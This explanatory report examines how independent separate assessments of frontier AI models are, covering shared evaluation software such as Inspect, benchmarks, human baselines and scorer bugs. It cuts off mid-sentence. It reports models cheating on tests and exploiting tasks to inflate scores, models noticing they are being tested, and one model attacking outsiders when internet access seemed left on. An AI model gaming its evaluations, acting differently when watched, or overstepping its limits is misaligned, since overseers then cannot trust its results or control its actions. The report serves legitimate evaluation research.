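# Shared software, tests and evaluators: how independent are separate assessments of a frontier AI model?

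## Why a model is assessed more than once

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, carry out long tasks with little supervision and answer expert questions in biology and chemistry. Governments and companies therefore want to know, preferably before release, whether a model could help someone launch a cyberattack or make a weapon, and whether it might act against the wishes of the people who run it. An assessment is an organization's published judgment of a model on these questions. It is based on one or more evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do.

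Many organizations now publish assessments. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* counted 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026, excluding developers' own reports. Someone who has three reports with the same verdict on one model will tend to treat them as three separate checks. How independent the checks are depends on how the assessors did the work and what they borrowed from one another.

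### Who assesses

The developer tests its own model first and usually has the deepest access to it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy that METR studied for the original 2024 edition used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that the company treats as a warning, such as being able to give real help with a biological weapon.

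Some governments have set up their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research body inside the British government. It says that it has more than 100 technical staff and that it tests leading models before and after launch. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers often gave it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its earlier assessments carry the old name.

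Third-party evaluators are organizations outside the developer that test its models. METR measures how long and difficult a task a model can finish on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people in charge of it. SecureBio tests for knowledge that could help someone cause a biological disaster. Until recently these groups mostly tested models from outside, through the kind of connection a customer would use. In autumn 2026 some of them began working inside developers, an arrangement that GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave METR researchers this kind of access in October. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards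 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month pilot with a team of six inside OpenAI.

Developers mostly choose who assesses their models, so the assessors change from model to model. Kelly (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI might not get to test the two companies' newest systems.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In a hypothetical task, an evaluator builds a practice network of three computers for a made-up firm. The model starts with no passwords on the outermost computer and has to reach a payroll file on the innermost one. The file contains a secret string of characters. After reading the string, the model must write a page explaining how it got in.

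The task is meant to help answer whether the model could let a person with little training break into a small company. Nobody can test that directly without doing damage, so evaluators use the payroll network in place of a real one and have to show that it is a good substitute. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe core assumptions of AI evaluation, including that such a substitute is a good one, that the evaluator has thought of the relevant threats, and that the test has drawn out the model's full ability. They argue that many such assumptions cannot currently be well justified.

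Testing a model on one network proves little. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low mark in one area is little evidence of how it would do in the others. Our evaluator would write perhaps thirty tasks of this kind. The set is a benchmark if the tasks and scoring rule stay fixed so that people can compare models on it.

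An evaluation framework is the software that starts the three machines, gives the model its instructions and tools, has the result marked, and keeps the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. Many assessors use the same framework, Inspect, which UK AISI built.

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold, which is a set of prompts and tools and a loop in which the model proposes a command, the software runs it, and the output goes back to the model for the next step. The loop ends when the model finishes or its budget runs out. The choice of scaffold and budget can decide the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which uses the word "harness" for roughly the same thing as a scaffold, cites a UK AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small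 chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so a model that fails to reach the payroll file may just have run out of tokens.

Evaluators then mark the model's answer. For the secret string, a single line of code can compare it with the right answer. Marking the written page takes judgment, so evaluators often use a grader model, a second AI model that marks the page against a list of points drawn up by experts. UK AISI checks its grader models against marks from human experts.

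The evaluator also needs a human comparison. Suppose security professionals took four hours to reach the payroll file. That time depends on who they were, whether they could search the internet and whether they had an incentive to try hard.

The evaluator's last step is to interpret the results. Even if the model reaches the file in only two attempts out of ten, an attacker who can make fifty attempts will probably get in, which is why OpenAI recommends that reports consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. The evaluator then has to decide what the results on payroll files imply for the original question about untrained attackers and small companies. UK AISI advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone, and uses them alongside experts who probe the model by hand and studies of how much the model helps real people.

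### Two reasons for a second assessor

Suppose the developer runs the payroll task ten times, the model fails every time, and the developer announces that the model cannot break into a small firm's network.

One reason to doubt the announcement is that the developer wants to sell the model, so it might have picked a weak scaffold or stopped testing once the results looked reassuring. The other reason is that the test may be faulty even if the developer's staff are honest. Perhaps the middle machine has a wrong setting and refuses every connection, so no human or model could have reached the file, and the staff never noticed.

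A government institute with no stake in sales now runs the developer's task files ten times and gets ten failures. This removes the conflict of interest, but the test still uses the broken machine. The AI Security Institute gives both kinds of reason for outside evaluation: it is free from conflicts of interest, and it provides a fuller picture of the model than developers may find themselves. An outsider who reruns the developer's test provides the first benefit but very little of the second.

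### Four kinds of independence

An assessor is usually called "independent" when it does not stand to gain or lose from the result. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets terms for evaluators who work inside companies. The companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and the evaluators must keep full editorial control. Evaluators can be paid, but the payment must not depend on their findings. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research asks clients for a fair market fee but rules out pay that depends on the outcome. It also recuses any staff member with a financial interest in the company under evaluation.

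Rules about money don't address the pressure on evaluators to keep their access to models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios in July 2026 that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Even a government institute with a public budget needs the company's permission to see a model before release.

Independence of method concerns the framework, scaffold, budget and scorer that an assessor uses to run and mark a test. Outside assessors have good reason to borrow the developer's methods, since the developer knows best how to get good work out of its model. UK AISI asks companies for their techniques and for their internal results, which it uses for calibration. OpenAI sends evaluators guidance on how to draw out a model's best performance, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. Evaluators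 who follow this advice are less likely to underrate the model by testing it badly. But if OpenAI's engineers have overlooked a technique, those evaluators may well overlook it too.

Test material, which consists of the tasks, answer keys, marking lists and human times, is separate from the scaffold. Two assessors could write entirely different scaffolds and still test the model on the same payroll network with the same broken machine.

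Assessments can also overlap through the people who decide which threats matter, write the tasks and settle the doubtful cases. Two institutes might each commission a new network but hire the same consultant, who believes that serious attackers always begin with a stolen password. Although the two networks would share no code, neither would test a break-in that starts any other way. Similar careers can create a milder overlap. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such experience makes assessors and developers more likely to find the same things obvious, though it is valuable and not a sign of bias.

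An assessor can have any of these without the others. For example, a developer's own staff might build a new network and scaffold and catch the broken machine that the institute missed, while still being employed by the company that wants to release the model.

### Errors that assessors share

Suppose that 100 models can reach payroll files, and that each of two assessors wrongly clears ten of them. Each wrong clearance is a miss, a failure to detect a dangerous capability. If the two assessors' misses are independent, about one of the 100 models will get past both. But suppose both assessors use the same network, and a fault in it blocks the route of attack that ten of the models tend to use. Both assessors will then miss the same ten models, so the second assessment will catch none of the models that the first one missed.

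Correlated errors are mistakes that two assessments make together more often than chance would predict. The fault in the network is their common cause, meaning a single fault or assumption that produces errors in several assessments at once.

Separate assessments can miss the same problem even if they don't share software. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Even with different tools, they would all have missed dangers that arose earlier, while the developer was training the model or using it internally. Assessors can also make the same mistake because of how the model behaves. Apollo Research (2026) notes that several recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, have speculated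 in their written reasoning that they were being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, every assessor who assumes that it behaves the same way outside tests will be wrong. How often this happens is uncertain. When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, the model's reasoning showed clear signs that it was aware of being tested in 52% of runs, but it still answered correctly.

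A shared error can make a model look either less or more dangerous than it is. The broken middle machine makes a capable model look harmless. But if the person who built the network left the secret string in a log file on the outermost machine, a model could read the log, hand in the string and get full marks without breaking into anything. Every assessor who used that network and checked only the string would then raise a false alarm.

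Real models do take such shortcuts. UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating can change a result a lot. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model can complete at a given reliability, at roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers found that some of the successes had come from exploiting the test, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. Whether a scoring error makes a model look more or less safe depends on what a high mark means. In a test of safeguards, where a high mark means that the model refused to help, a grader model that mistakes a hedged but useful answer for a refusal makes the tested model look safer than it is.

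In the payroll task example, the developer and the institute each recorded ten failures. They would get this result if the model could not break in, but also if the middle machine refused every connection, so their agreement gives no ground for preferring either explanation. The agreement still has some value because it makes other explanations unlikely, such as the developer making up its figures or having a run of bad luck. A third assessor with the same files would report ten more failures in either case.

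Finding the fault requires looking at something other than the score. A security professional could attempt the same network and get stuck at the second computer too. Someone could read the transcripts and see correct commands repeatedly fail there. Or an assessor could build a different network, on which the model might succeed six times out of ten. The first result might still be sound, because the new network might just be easier, but the two assessors would have a disagreement to investigate, which they didn't have when both saw the model fail.

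## Finding out what each assessment rests on

In the payroll example, anyone who knew that the institute had reused the developer's files would have treated the two sets of ten failures as one test. Readers of real assessments usually have to find out about such reuse themselves. They can start by drawing up a table with one row per assessment and one column for each thing that two assessors might share.

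### What to record

Eight columns cover most of what matters: the organization, its evaluation framework and version, the benchmarks, the scaffold, the scorer or grader model, the human baseline (the human results that the assessor compares with the model's), the model version and the assessor's access to it, and the author of the risk scenario. The scenario's author is whoever decided which harm the test should represent, such as an untrained attacker breaking into a small firm.

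Recording only a component's name is often not enough. Under "scorer", for instance, the reader should also note how the assessor treats doubtful runs. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating runs as failures, it estimated the model's time horizon at 50% reliability to be about 11.3 hours. The estimate was 71 hours when it excluded those runs and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Two assessors with identical transcripts could therefore publish estimates that differ by a factor of more than twenty. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

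The setup around the model can matter just as much. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports two results on ARC-AGI-3, the lower of which came from the benchmark's standard testing software. A reader who wrote only "ARC-AGI-3" in the table could not explain the gap.

The access column should include the conditions of access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). It also supplied a Codex setup guide written for outside assessors in general. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it. But it acknowledged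 that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

### Where to look

Most of the entries come from assessors' own reports and from system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. System cards change after publication, so it helps to record the date of the version used. For example, OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it on three later days that month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured evaluation.

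Some assessors disclose much of what their results rest on. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, it named its scaffold (the basic agent that comes with Inspect), the token budgets, the hardware and the organizations behind several of the benchmarks. Readers can therefore see that OpenAI built one of the benchmarks CAISI used to compare DeepSeek's model with OpenAI's. The choice of benchmarks also helps explain why the model looked weaker in CAISI's evaluation than in DeepSeek's. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark, so a badly configured model is unlikely to explain the difference.

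The log files that an evaluation framework writes as it runs can supply the prompts, settings and individual answers that a report omits. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current figures, links to raw data and analysis code, for example. Cyber evaluators have good reason to publish less. Irregular, a company that tests models' ability to attack computer systems, withheld technical details from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* because some of the flaws the model found may still exist in software that people use.

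If a government paid for outside work on an assessment, a procurement notice may name a contractor that the assessment doesn't mention. Not every assessment has a contract to find. METR, for example, takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and tokens.

### What assessors tend to leave out

The entries on access and money are the hardest to fill. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organizations. It scored each report from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine items that readers need to interpret the results. The average score was 0.86. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 on how, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the assessors were chosen and paid. Thirteen of the 20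 gave no information on access, and 17 gave none on integrity. The scores measure only disclosure, so a well-run test with a thin report would score badly.

Disclosure also varies within a single report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports on chemical and biological tests against a list of reporting criteria. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Developers also reported differently on the same test, SecureBio's virology questions. This is a reason to fill in the table test by test before condensing each assessment into a row.

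Two projects from June 2026 looked at evaluation results on a much larger scale. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) created a common format for results and a public repository that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. A record has sections for who ran the evaluation, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, the results and, optionally, the individual answers. These five sections match several columns of the table, but none is devoted to human baselines or risk scenarios. The team found results in 31 formats. The repository keeps conflicting results side by side, such as the scores of 63.7 and 48.8 published for LLaMA 65B on the same general-knowledge exam, which came from different evaluation frameworks.

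Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a tool that checks such records for gaps and applied it to about 102,000 results from 30 organizations. They counted each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method as one case. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or a sampling setting. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same thing, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of these details and the developers none. These figures probably overstate how much assessors conceal, because a gap in the database may only mean that nobody has copied the detail out of an appendix.

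In their data, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, so most published scores have had no second measurement. Where several organizations had reported results, the scores differed by more than 5% for 51.9% of those combinations. Two scores under the same benchmark name may therefore come from quite different tests.

The studies share some data and an author. *Evaluation Cards* takes its data on test runs from *Every Eval Ever*, and Anka Reuel co-wrote both papers and *Audit Cards*. An error in the shared repository would affect both 2026 studies but not the 2025 scores, which come from a separate reading of reports.

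### Six assessments of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its system card contains the company's own tests and summaries of outside work by UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan, which tests how well models resist manipulation. The entries below come from the card and Irregular's separate report. "Not disclosed" means neither document gives the answer. A "helpful-only" version is one the developer has prepared to rarely refuse dangerous requests.

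| Organization | Framework and version | Benchmarks | Scaffold | Scorer or grader model | Human baseline | Model version and access | Author of risk scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | Four public cyber benchmarks; SecureBio's virology test; many others | Codex for some tests; otherwise mostly not disclosed | GPT-5.4 Thinking for one behavior measure; code checks for some cyber tests; otherwise mostly not disclosed | 36 virologists (from SecureBio); 19 and 12 scientists on two other biology tests | Astra, often without production safeguards; helpful-only for some biology tests | OpenAI, in its Preparedness Framework |
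| UK AISI | Inspect Petri (internal version) for one test; otherwise not disclosed | Supply-chain attack test; sabotage tests; four tests of reasoning | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Raw reasoning visible; version not disclosed | UK AISI for the supply-chain test; otherwise not disclosed |
| Apollo Research | Not disclosed | Six environments for deception and sabotage | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two | Not disclosed |
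| SecureBio | Not disclosed | Its virology test (VCT), VCT-v2, HPCT, WCB, ReproBAIT, Advanced Screening Evasion | Not disclosed | Expert review of one response; grader model not disclosed | 36 virologists for VCT; otherwise not disclosed | Pre-release version, helpful-only version and two with safeguards | Not disclosed |
| Irregular | Not disclosed | FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench, Atomic Challenges | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
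| Gray Swan | Not disclosed | 1,810 attacks from its IPI Arena | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Version with safeguards on | Not disclosed |

Astra nominally has six assessments, but at most three address any one question. OpenAI and one outside group covered each of four questions: SecureBio tested biological abilities, Irregular tested cyber abilities, Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could hijack the model, and UK AISI looked at how well people could monitor its reasoning. OpenAI, UK AISI and Apollo all assessed whether Astra deceives people or oversteps its instructions.

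The two biology rows share a test and a human baseline. Both organizations ran SecureBio's virology questions, and OpenAI's warning level for that test, 31%, comes from the 36 virologists in SecureBio's study. OpenAI recorded a score of 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct answers. SecureBio recorded 57.8% after leaving refusals out. If OpenAI's lower figure treats refusals as wrong, about 7% of the answers were refusals, and SecureBio's method would have given OpenAI a score of roughly 60%. The two runs agree closely, which makes an error in either one unlikely, but their agreement does not show whether the questions measure the skills someone would need in a laboratory. A modest fault in the baseline wouldn't change the conclusion, since Astra scored well above the warning level. SecureBio's assessment is more than a repeat of OpenAI's, because it included tests that do not appear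 among OpenAI's own, such as one in which Astra had to reproduce biological AI models from published papers.

The cyber rows share no named benchmark, and their findings partly conflict. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without human help. It broke into a build that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents, which are additional copies that work on parts of the problem. Irregular doesn't report its scaffold or budget, so outsiders can't tell whether its targets were harder or its runs smaller.

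UK AISI tested for overstepping differently from OpenAI and found something that a rerun of OpenAI's test might have missed. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking tasks and planted a vulnerable service nearby that it was not supposed to touch. Astra never attacked it. UK AISI also used difficult hacking tasks, but in a simulated setting where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outsiders, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. Instructions that more explicitly ruled out internet access reduced this to 2 of 500. UK AISI cautioned that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and that it was unclear how much this affected its behavior.

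Apart from the virology test and its baseline, the table shows little sharing, but it has too many gaps for that to be reassuring. Leaving aside names and benchmarks, 22 of the 30 cells for the five outside assessors contain only "not disclosed". UK AISI is the only assessor with a named framework, so the table can't show whether any given pair of the six assessors used the same one. All five outside assessors relied on OpenAI for a model to test before release. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

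A later measurement had a more independent check. UK AISI estimated that Astra, when it can't write out its reasoning, solves half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes from a separate team, which used its own, broader collection of tasks. Leaked mathematics problems alone would not explain both results. The agreement is still weak evidence, because Astra solved nearly all of the separate team's tasks and the team knew UK AISI's figure when it wrote up its own.

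### One measurement, two publishers

Sometimes two rows contain the same measurement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, lists models' time horizons on its page *METR Time Horizons*, using figures taken directly from METR's analysis. Only METR ran the models, but someone who found the same time horizon on both sites might think two organizations had measured it.

An error in early 2026 made the difference concrete. METR gives a model a set of tasks, records how often it succeeds, and fits a curve that relates success to the time a human would need:

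p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so h, the 50% time horizon, is the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%. METR meant to choose the h and β that best fitted the results, but its calculation also included a regularization penalty on β², which made every curve too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, and a shallow curve can match those successes only if its 50% point moves to longer tasks. The penalty therefore tended to exaggerate the horizons of the strongest models.

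METR corrected the mistake on March 3, 2026, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figures Epoch had taken from METR contained the same error, so comparing the two sites could not have revealed it. The error was small compared with METR's stated uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in either direction. But someone who averaged the two sites' figures, or narrowed the uncertainty range because the figures agreed, would have been overconfident.

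Epoch could have provided a partial check by fitting its own curve to METR's data, without running any models. METR later tried several other reasonable curves, and some lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A separate analysis can expose a faulty calculation, though it would still rely on METR's tasks and human times. The table should record who did the analysis as well as who ran the test, most naturally in the scorer column.

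Readers can also double-count the Astra assessments. Irregular's result of 86 solved challenges out of 226 appears both in its own report and in OpenAI's card, so it belongs in one row. On September 28, more than three weeks after the card came out, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an article about Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. UK AISI had said in the card that it was running follow-up experiments, so the article may include new runs, which a reader has to separate from those already counted.

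A joint assessment also gets a single row, with both names in the organization column. For example, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) is an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, published in July by two governments' institutes. An error in its 41 exploit-development tasks would affect both institutes' conclusions.

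## The evaluation software that most assessors use

Only one of the six Astra assessors named its evaluation framework. Other documents fill some of the gaps in the table's framework column, and most of them point to the same program, Inspect. UK AISI released it as open-source software on May 10, 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) presented the release as a way to make safety testing more consistent around the world. UK AISI now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, which Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, founded.

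### How Inspect runs a test

According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, an evaluation combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of samples, each with an input (the prompt the model receives) and a target (the right answer or guidance for marking). In the payroll task, the input would be the instructions and the target would be the secret string.

The solver gets an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends the prompt once and collects the reply. A task with many steps needs an agent as its solver. Inspect includes one called react, which runs the usual scaffold loop until the model submits an answer. An evaluator can also use an outside agent such as OpenAI's Codex.

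Tools are the actions the agent can take, such as running a shell command or Python code. Inspect runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the model away from the evaluator's own machines. The three payroll computers would be in the sandbox.

The scorer then marks the answer. One built-in scorer, `includes`, gives full marks if the target appears anywhere in what the model submitted, which would be enough to check the secret string. For the written page, Inspect has scorers that pass the answer to a grader model. Inspect also logs the prompts, replies, tool calls and marks, and people can read the log in a viewer or analyze it with other programs.

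An evaluator can replace almost any of these parts. Two assessors who both use Inspect might therefore share nearly everything, or they might use different tasks, agents and scorers and share only the underlying code that connects to the model's provider, enforces limits and writes the log. Readers can't tell which is the case from seeing "Inspect" in the framework column.

### The library and the playbook

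Inspect Evals is a library of more than 200 ready-made tests in coding, reasoning, knowledge and other areas, which assessors can use instead of writing every test themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched it in November 2024 with the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a London organization. Arcadia Impact managed the library under contract to UK AISI from January 2025. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, is the current maintainer, according to its *Inspect Evals* (2026). It accepts new code only from contributors it has already approved, and asks everyone else to report problems and upload the logs that show them.

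A small staff has maintained the library. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding request from autumn 2025, said the project had budget for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time people after asking for three. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from grant money he allocates and wrote that a larger funder should support the work. The request lists UK AISI, CAISI and METR as users. It also quotes a UK AISI researcher as saying that CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on a public copy from Inspect Evals. A mistake in that copy could therefore have affected the work of both governments.

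The maintainers warned in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) that such libraries could become "single points of failure" and spread errors through the research community. To catch errors, people read the logs to check that a human or a frontier model can complete the samples. They also run frontier models on part of each new test and investigate when the score differs from the published one by more than 5%. To save money, contributors often used only 10% to 20% of the questions, or as many as $100 would cover, so this comparison could easily miss a fault that affects only a few questions.

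UK AISI also published its Engineering Playbook in June 2026. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides testing infrastructure into five layers. Evaluate is the evaluation framework, Isolate contains untrusted code, Connect manages researchers' calls to model providers, Run is the platform researchers work from, and Scale supplies the computing power to host the largest open models. Organizations can adopt one layer or use all five as the plan for their own platform.

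A fault in the lower layers can affect a test even when the tasks and the scorer are unaffected. In October 2026, for example, UK AISI fixed Inspect's support for a proxy, which is software that sits between the evaluator and several model providers. The fix let xAI's Grok models keep their reasoning from one turn to the next. Earlier tests of Grok through that proxy may have used a model that retained less of its reasoning than the one xAI sells.

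### Who uses Inspect

CAISI runs evaluations with the open-source framework Inspect, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). It also used Inspect to build its cheating detector, which has several AI models score each transcript for known kinds of cheating and then combines their scores.

METR used to run its tests on Vivaria, which it wrote itself. METR's *Vivaria* announces that METR is moving to Inspect and advises others to use Inspect for new projects. A METR staff member, quoted in UK AISI's post on the playbook, called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect.

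Apollo Research now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. It did not disclose which framework it used to test Astra, but it was probably Inspect, in which case UK AISI and Apollo both tested Astra on the same framework.

The evidence is weaker for other governments. UK AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools, but doesn't name them. When the library launched, UK AISI said Inspect had more than 50 contributors, including other safety institutes and frontier developers. But contributing code doesn't prove that an organization uses Inspect for its own assessments, since a developer might contribute simply to make its models work with the software.

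Evidence about what developers run is mostly indirect. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an alignment audit, a search for unwanted behavior, that used an internal tool built from Petri 2.0. Petri is Anthropic's software for putting a model into invented scenarios, and UK AISI lists it among the frameworks that extend Inspect. The card doesn't mention Inspect, so xAI may have removed that part. Even so, xAI's tool and UK AISI's own version of Inspect Petri, which the institute used for one test in its work on Astra, both derive from Petri. Inspect Evals also contains capability tests from Google DeepMind, but that doesn't show what Google runs before a release.

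At least two governments' institutes and two of the best-known third-party evaluators say they use Inspect. We found no such statement from OpenAI, SecureBio, Irregular or Gray Swan.

### Why Apollo gave up its own framework

Apollo Research adopted Inspect after a three-month trial, when UK AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. Apollo had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own small framework, so it had something to lose by switching, and *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the arguments for and against.

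Apollo switched mainly to save effort and make cooperation easier. Every evaluator needs secure sandboxes and ways to run tasks at scale, and Apollo thought it wasteful for each to build them alone. It had also found converting its tests for partners who used other software "quite painful". A common framework would let teams compare code and discuss methods in the same terms. The Inspect team also impressed Apollo, sometimes building a feature it had requested by the next morning.

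But by switching to Inspect, Apollo would lose control over basic design decisions. Its own framework put more weight than Inspect did on type safety, which catches certain programming mistakes before a test runs. General-purpose software would be more complicated than Apollo needed, and new features might arrive later. Moving the old tests could take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

Apollo's list of drawbacks did not include the risk of making the same mistake as another assessor. The omission is understandable, since Apollo's reasons all concern how well it could do its own work, and by that standard it probably chose well. The risk affects people who later read Apollo's report next to UK AISI's and take them for two separate checks.

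### Two faults that UK AISI fixed

UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the changes in each version of Inspect. It covers 27 versions between August 30 and October 31, 2026 alone, so two assessors who both say they used Inspect may have run different versions. Most of the changes are unrelated to scores.

Version 0.3.277, released on October 6, fixed two scorers, exact and f1. Exact gives full marks when the answer matches the target, and f1 gives partial credit for words the two share. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, exact first normalizes both texts to remove differences that shouldn't count, such as capital letters and punctuation. This can reduce a target that is only a punctuation mark to an empty string. For example, a question might ask which symbol joins two pieces of text in a programming language, with a plus sign as the target. Before the fix, the scorer could award a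 perfect score when it compared the answer with the empty string.

The fault could have affected anyone who used either scorer on a dataset with such targets. It raises scores, so in a test of hacking or biology it would make a model look more dangerous than it is. The results would rarely look odd, because nobody investigates 20 correct answers among several hundred. A careful reader of the logs might still find the fault. Since late September, these scorers have recorded a reason when the model returns nothing, so a blank answer with full marks would stand out. But UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* cautions that a missing reason does not prove that the scoring worked.

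The other fault affected Google's Gemini models. Until version 0.3.287, released on October 31, long Gemini responses could be cut off by a cap on the output from a single request. This could only have affected assessors who tested Gemini through Inspect's connection to Google and needed long responses. Incomplete answers usually lose marks, so Gemini would look weaker than it is, including in comparisons with other models. In a test of safeguards, a dangerous answer cut short might also be judged harmless. Someone who read the transcript would see the text end abruptly, but the fault would be hard to spot from the score alone, because it is not unusual for a model to do slightly worse than expected.

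Other entries from the same weeks show how varied these faults are. They describe what changed but seldom how the change affected scores, so most of the last two columns is inference.

| Version (2026) | Before the fix | Likely effect on scores | Would it look odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3.262 (September 2) | A grader model's garbled verdict, "CI", counted as correct | Up | Only to someone reading the grader's output |
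| 0.3.262 (September 2) | A scorer that searches for a pattern marked every answer wrong if the evaluator had written the pattern in a certain way | Down to zero | Yes |
| 0.3.264 (September 16) | A multiple-choice letter in bold, brackets or mathematical formatting counted as wrong | Down, for models that format answers this way | Only to someone reading the answers |
| 0.3.270 (September 25) | The f1 scorer ignored repeated words | Up or down | No |
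| 0.3.273 (September 29) | With one grader setting, the wrong model could do the marking when a task ran on several models | Unclear | Only to someone who checked which model had marked |

The multiple-choice fault is the most troubling of these for anyone comparing models. A model that tends to put its answers in bold would lose marks for formatting with every assessor who used that part of Inspect.

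A changelog entry proves that a fault existed, but not that it made any published assessment wrong. That would happen only if an assessor ran an affected version, used the affected feature on data that triggered the fault, and didn't notice. None of these entries mentions an assessment, and outsiders usually can't check whether one was affected, because assessors rarely publish the version they ran. An assessor who updates the test library may also still have an outdated framework. The November release of Inspect Evals requires Inspect 0.3.285 or later, which rules out the empty-target fault, but an assessor could meet that requirement and still have the Gemini fault.

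### What a small fault does to several scores

Take an invented test of 500 questions. Twenty of them have targets that shrink to an empty string, and the software gives full marks for all twenty whatever the model answers. If q is the share of those twenty that the model would have got right anyway, its score rises by

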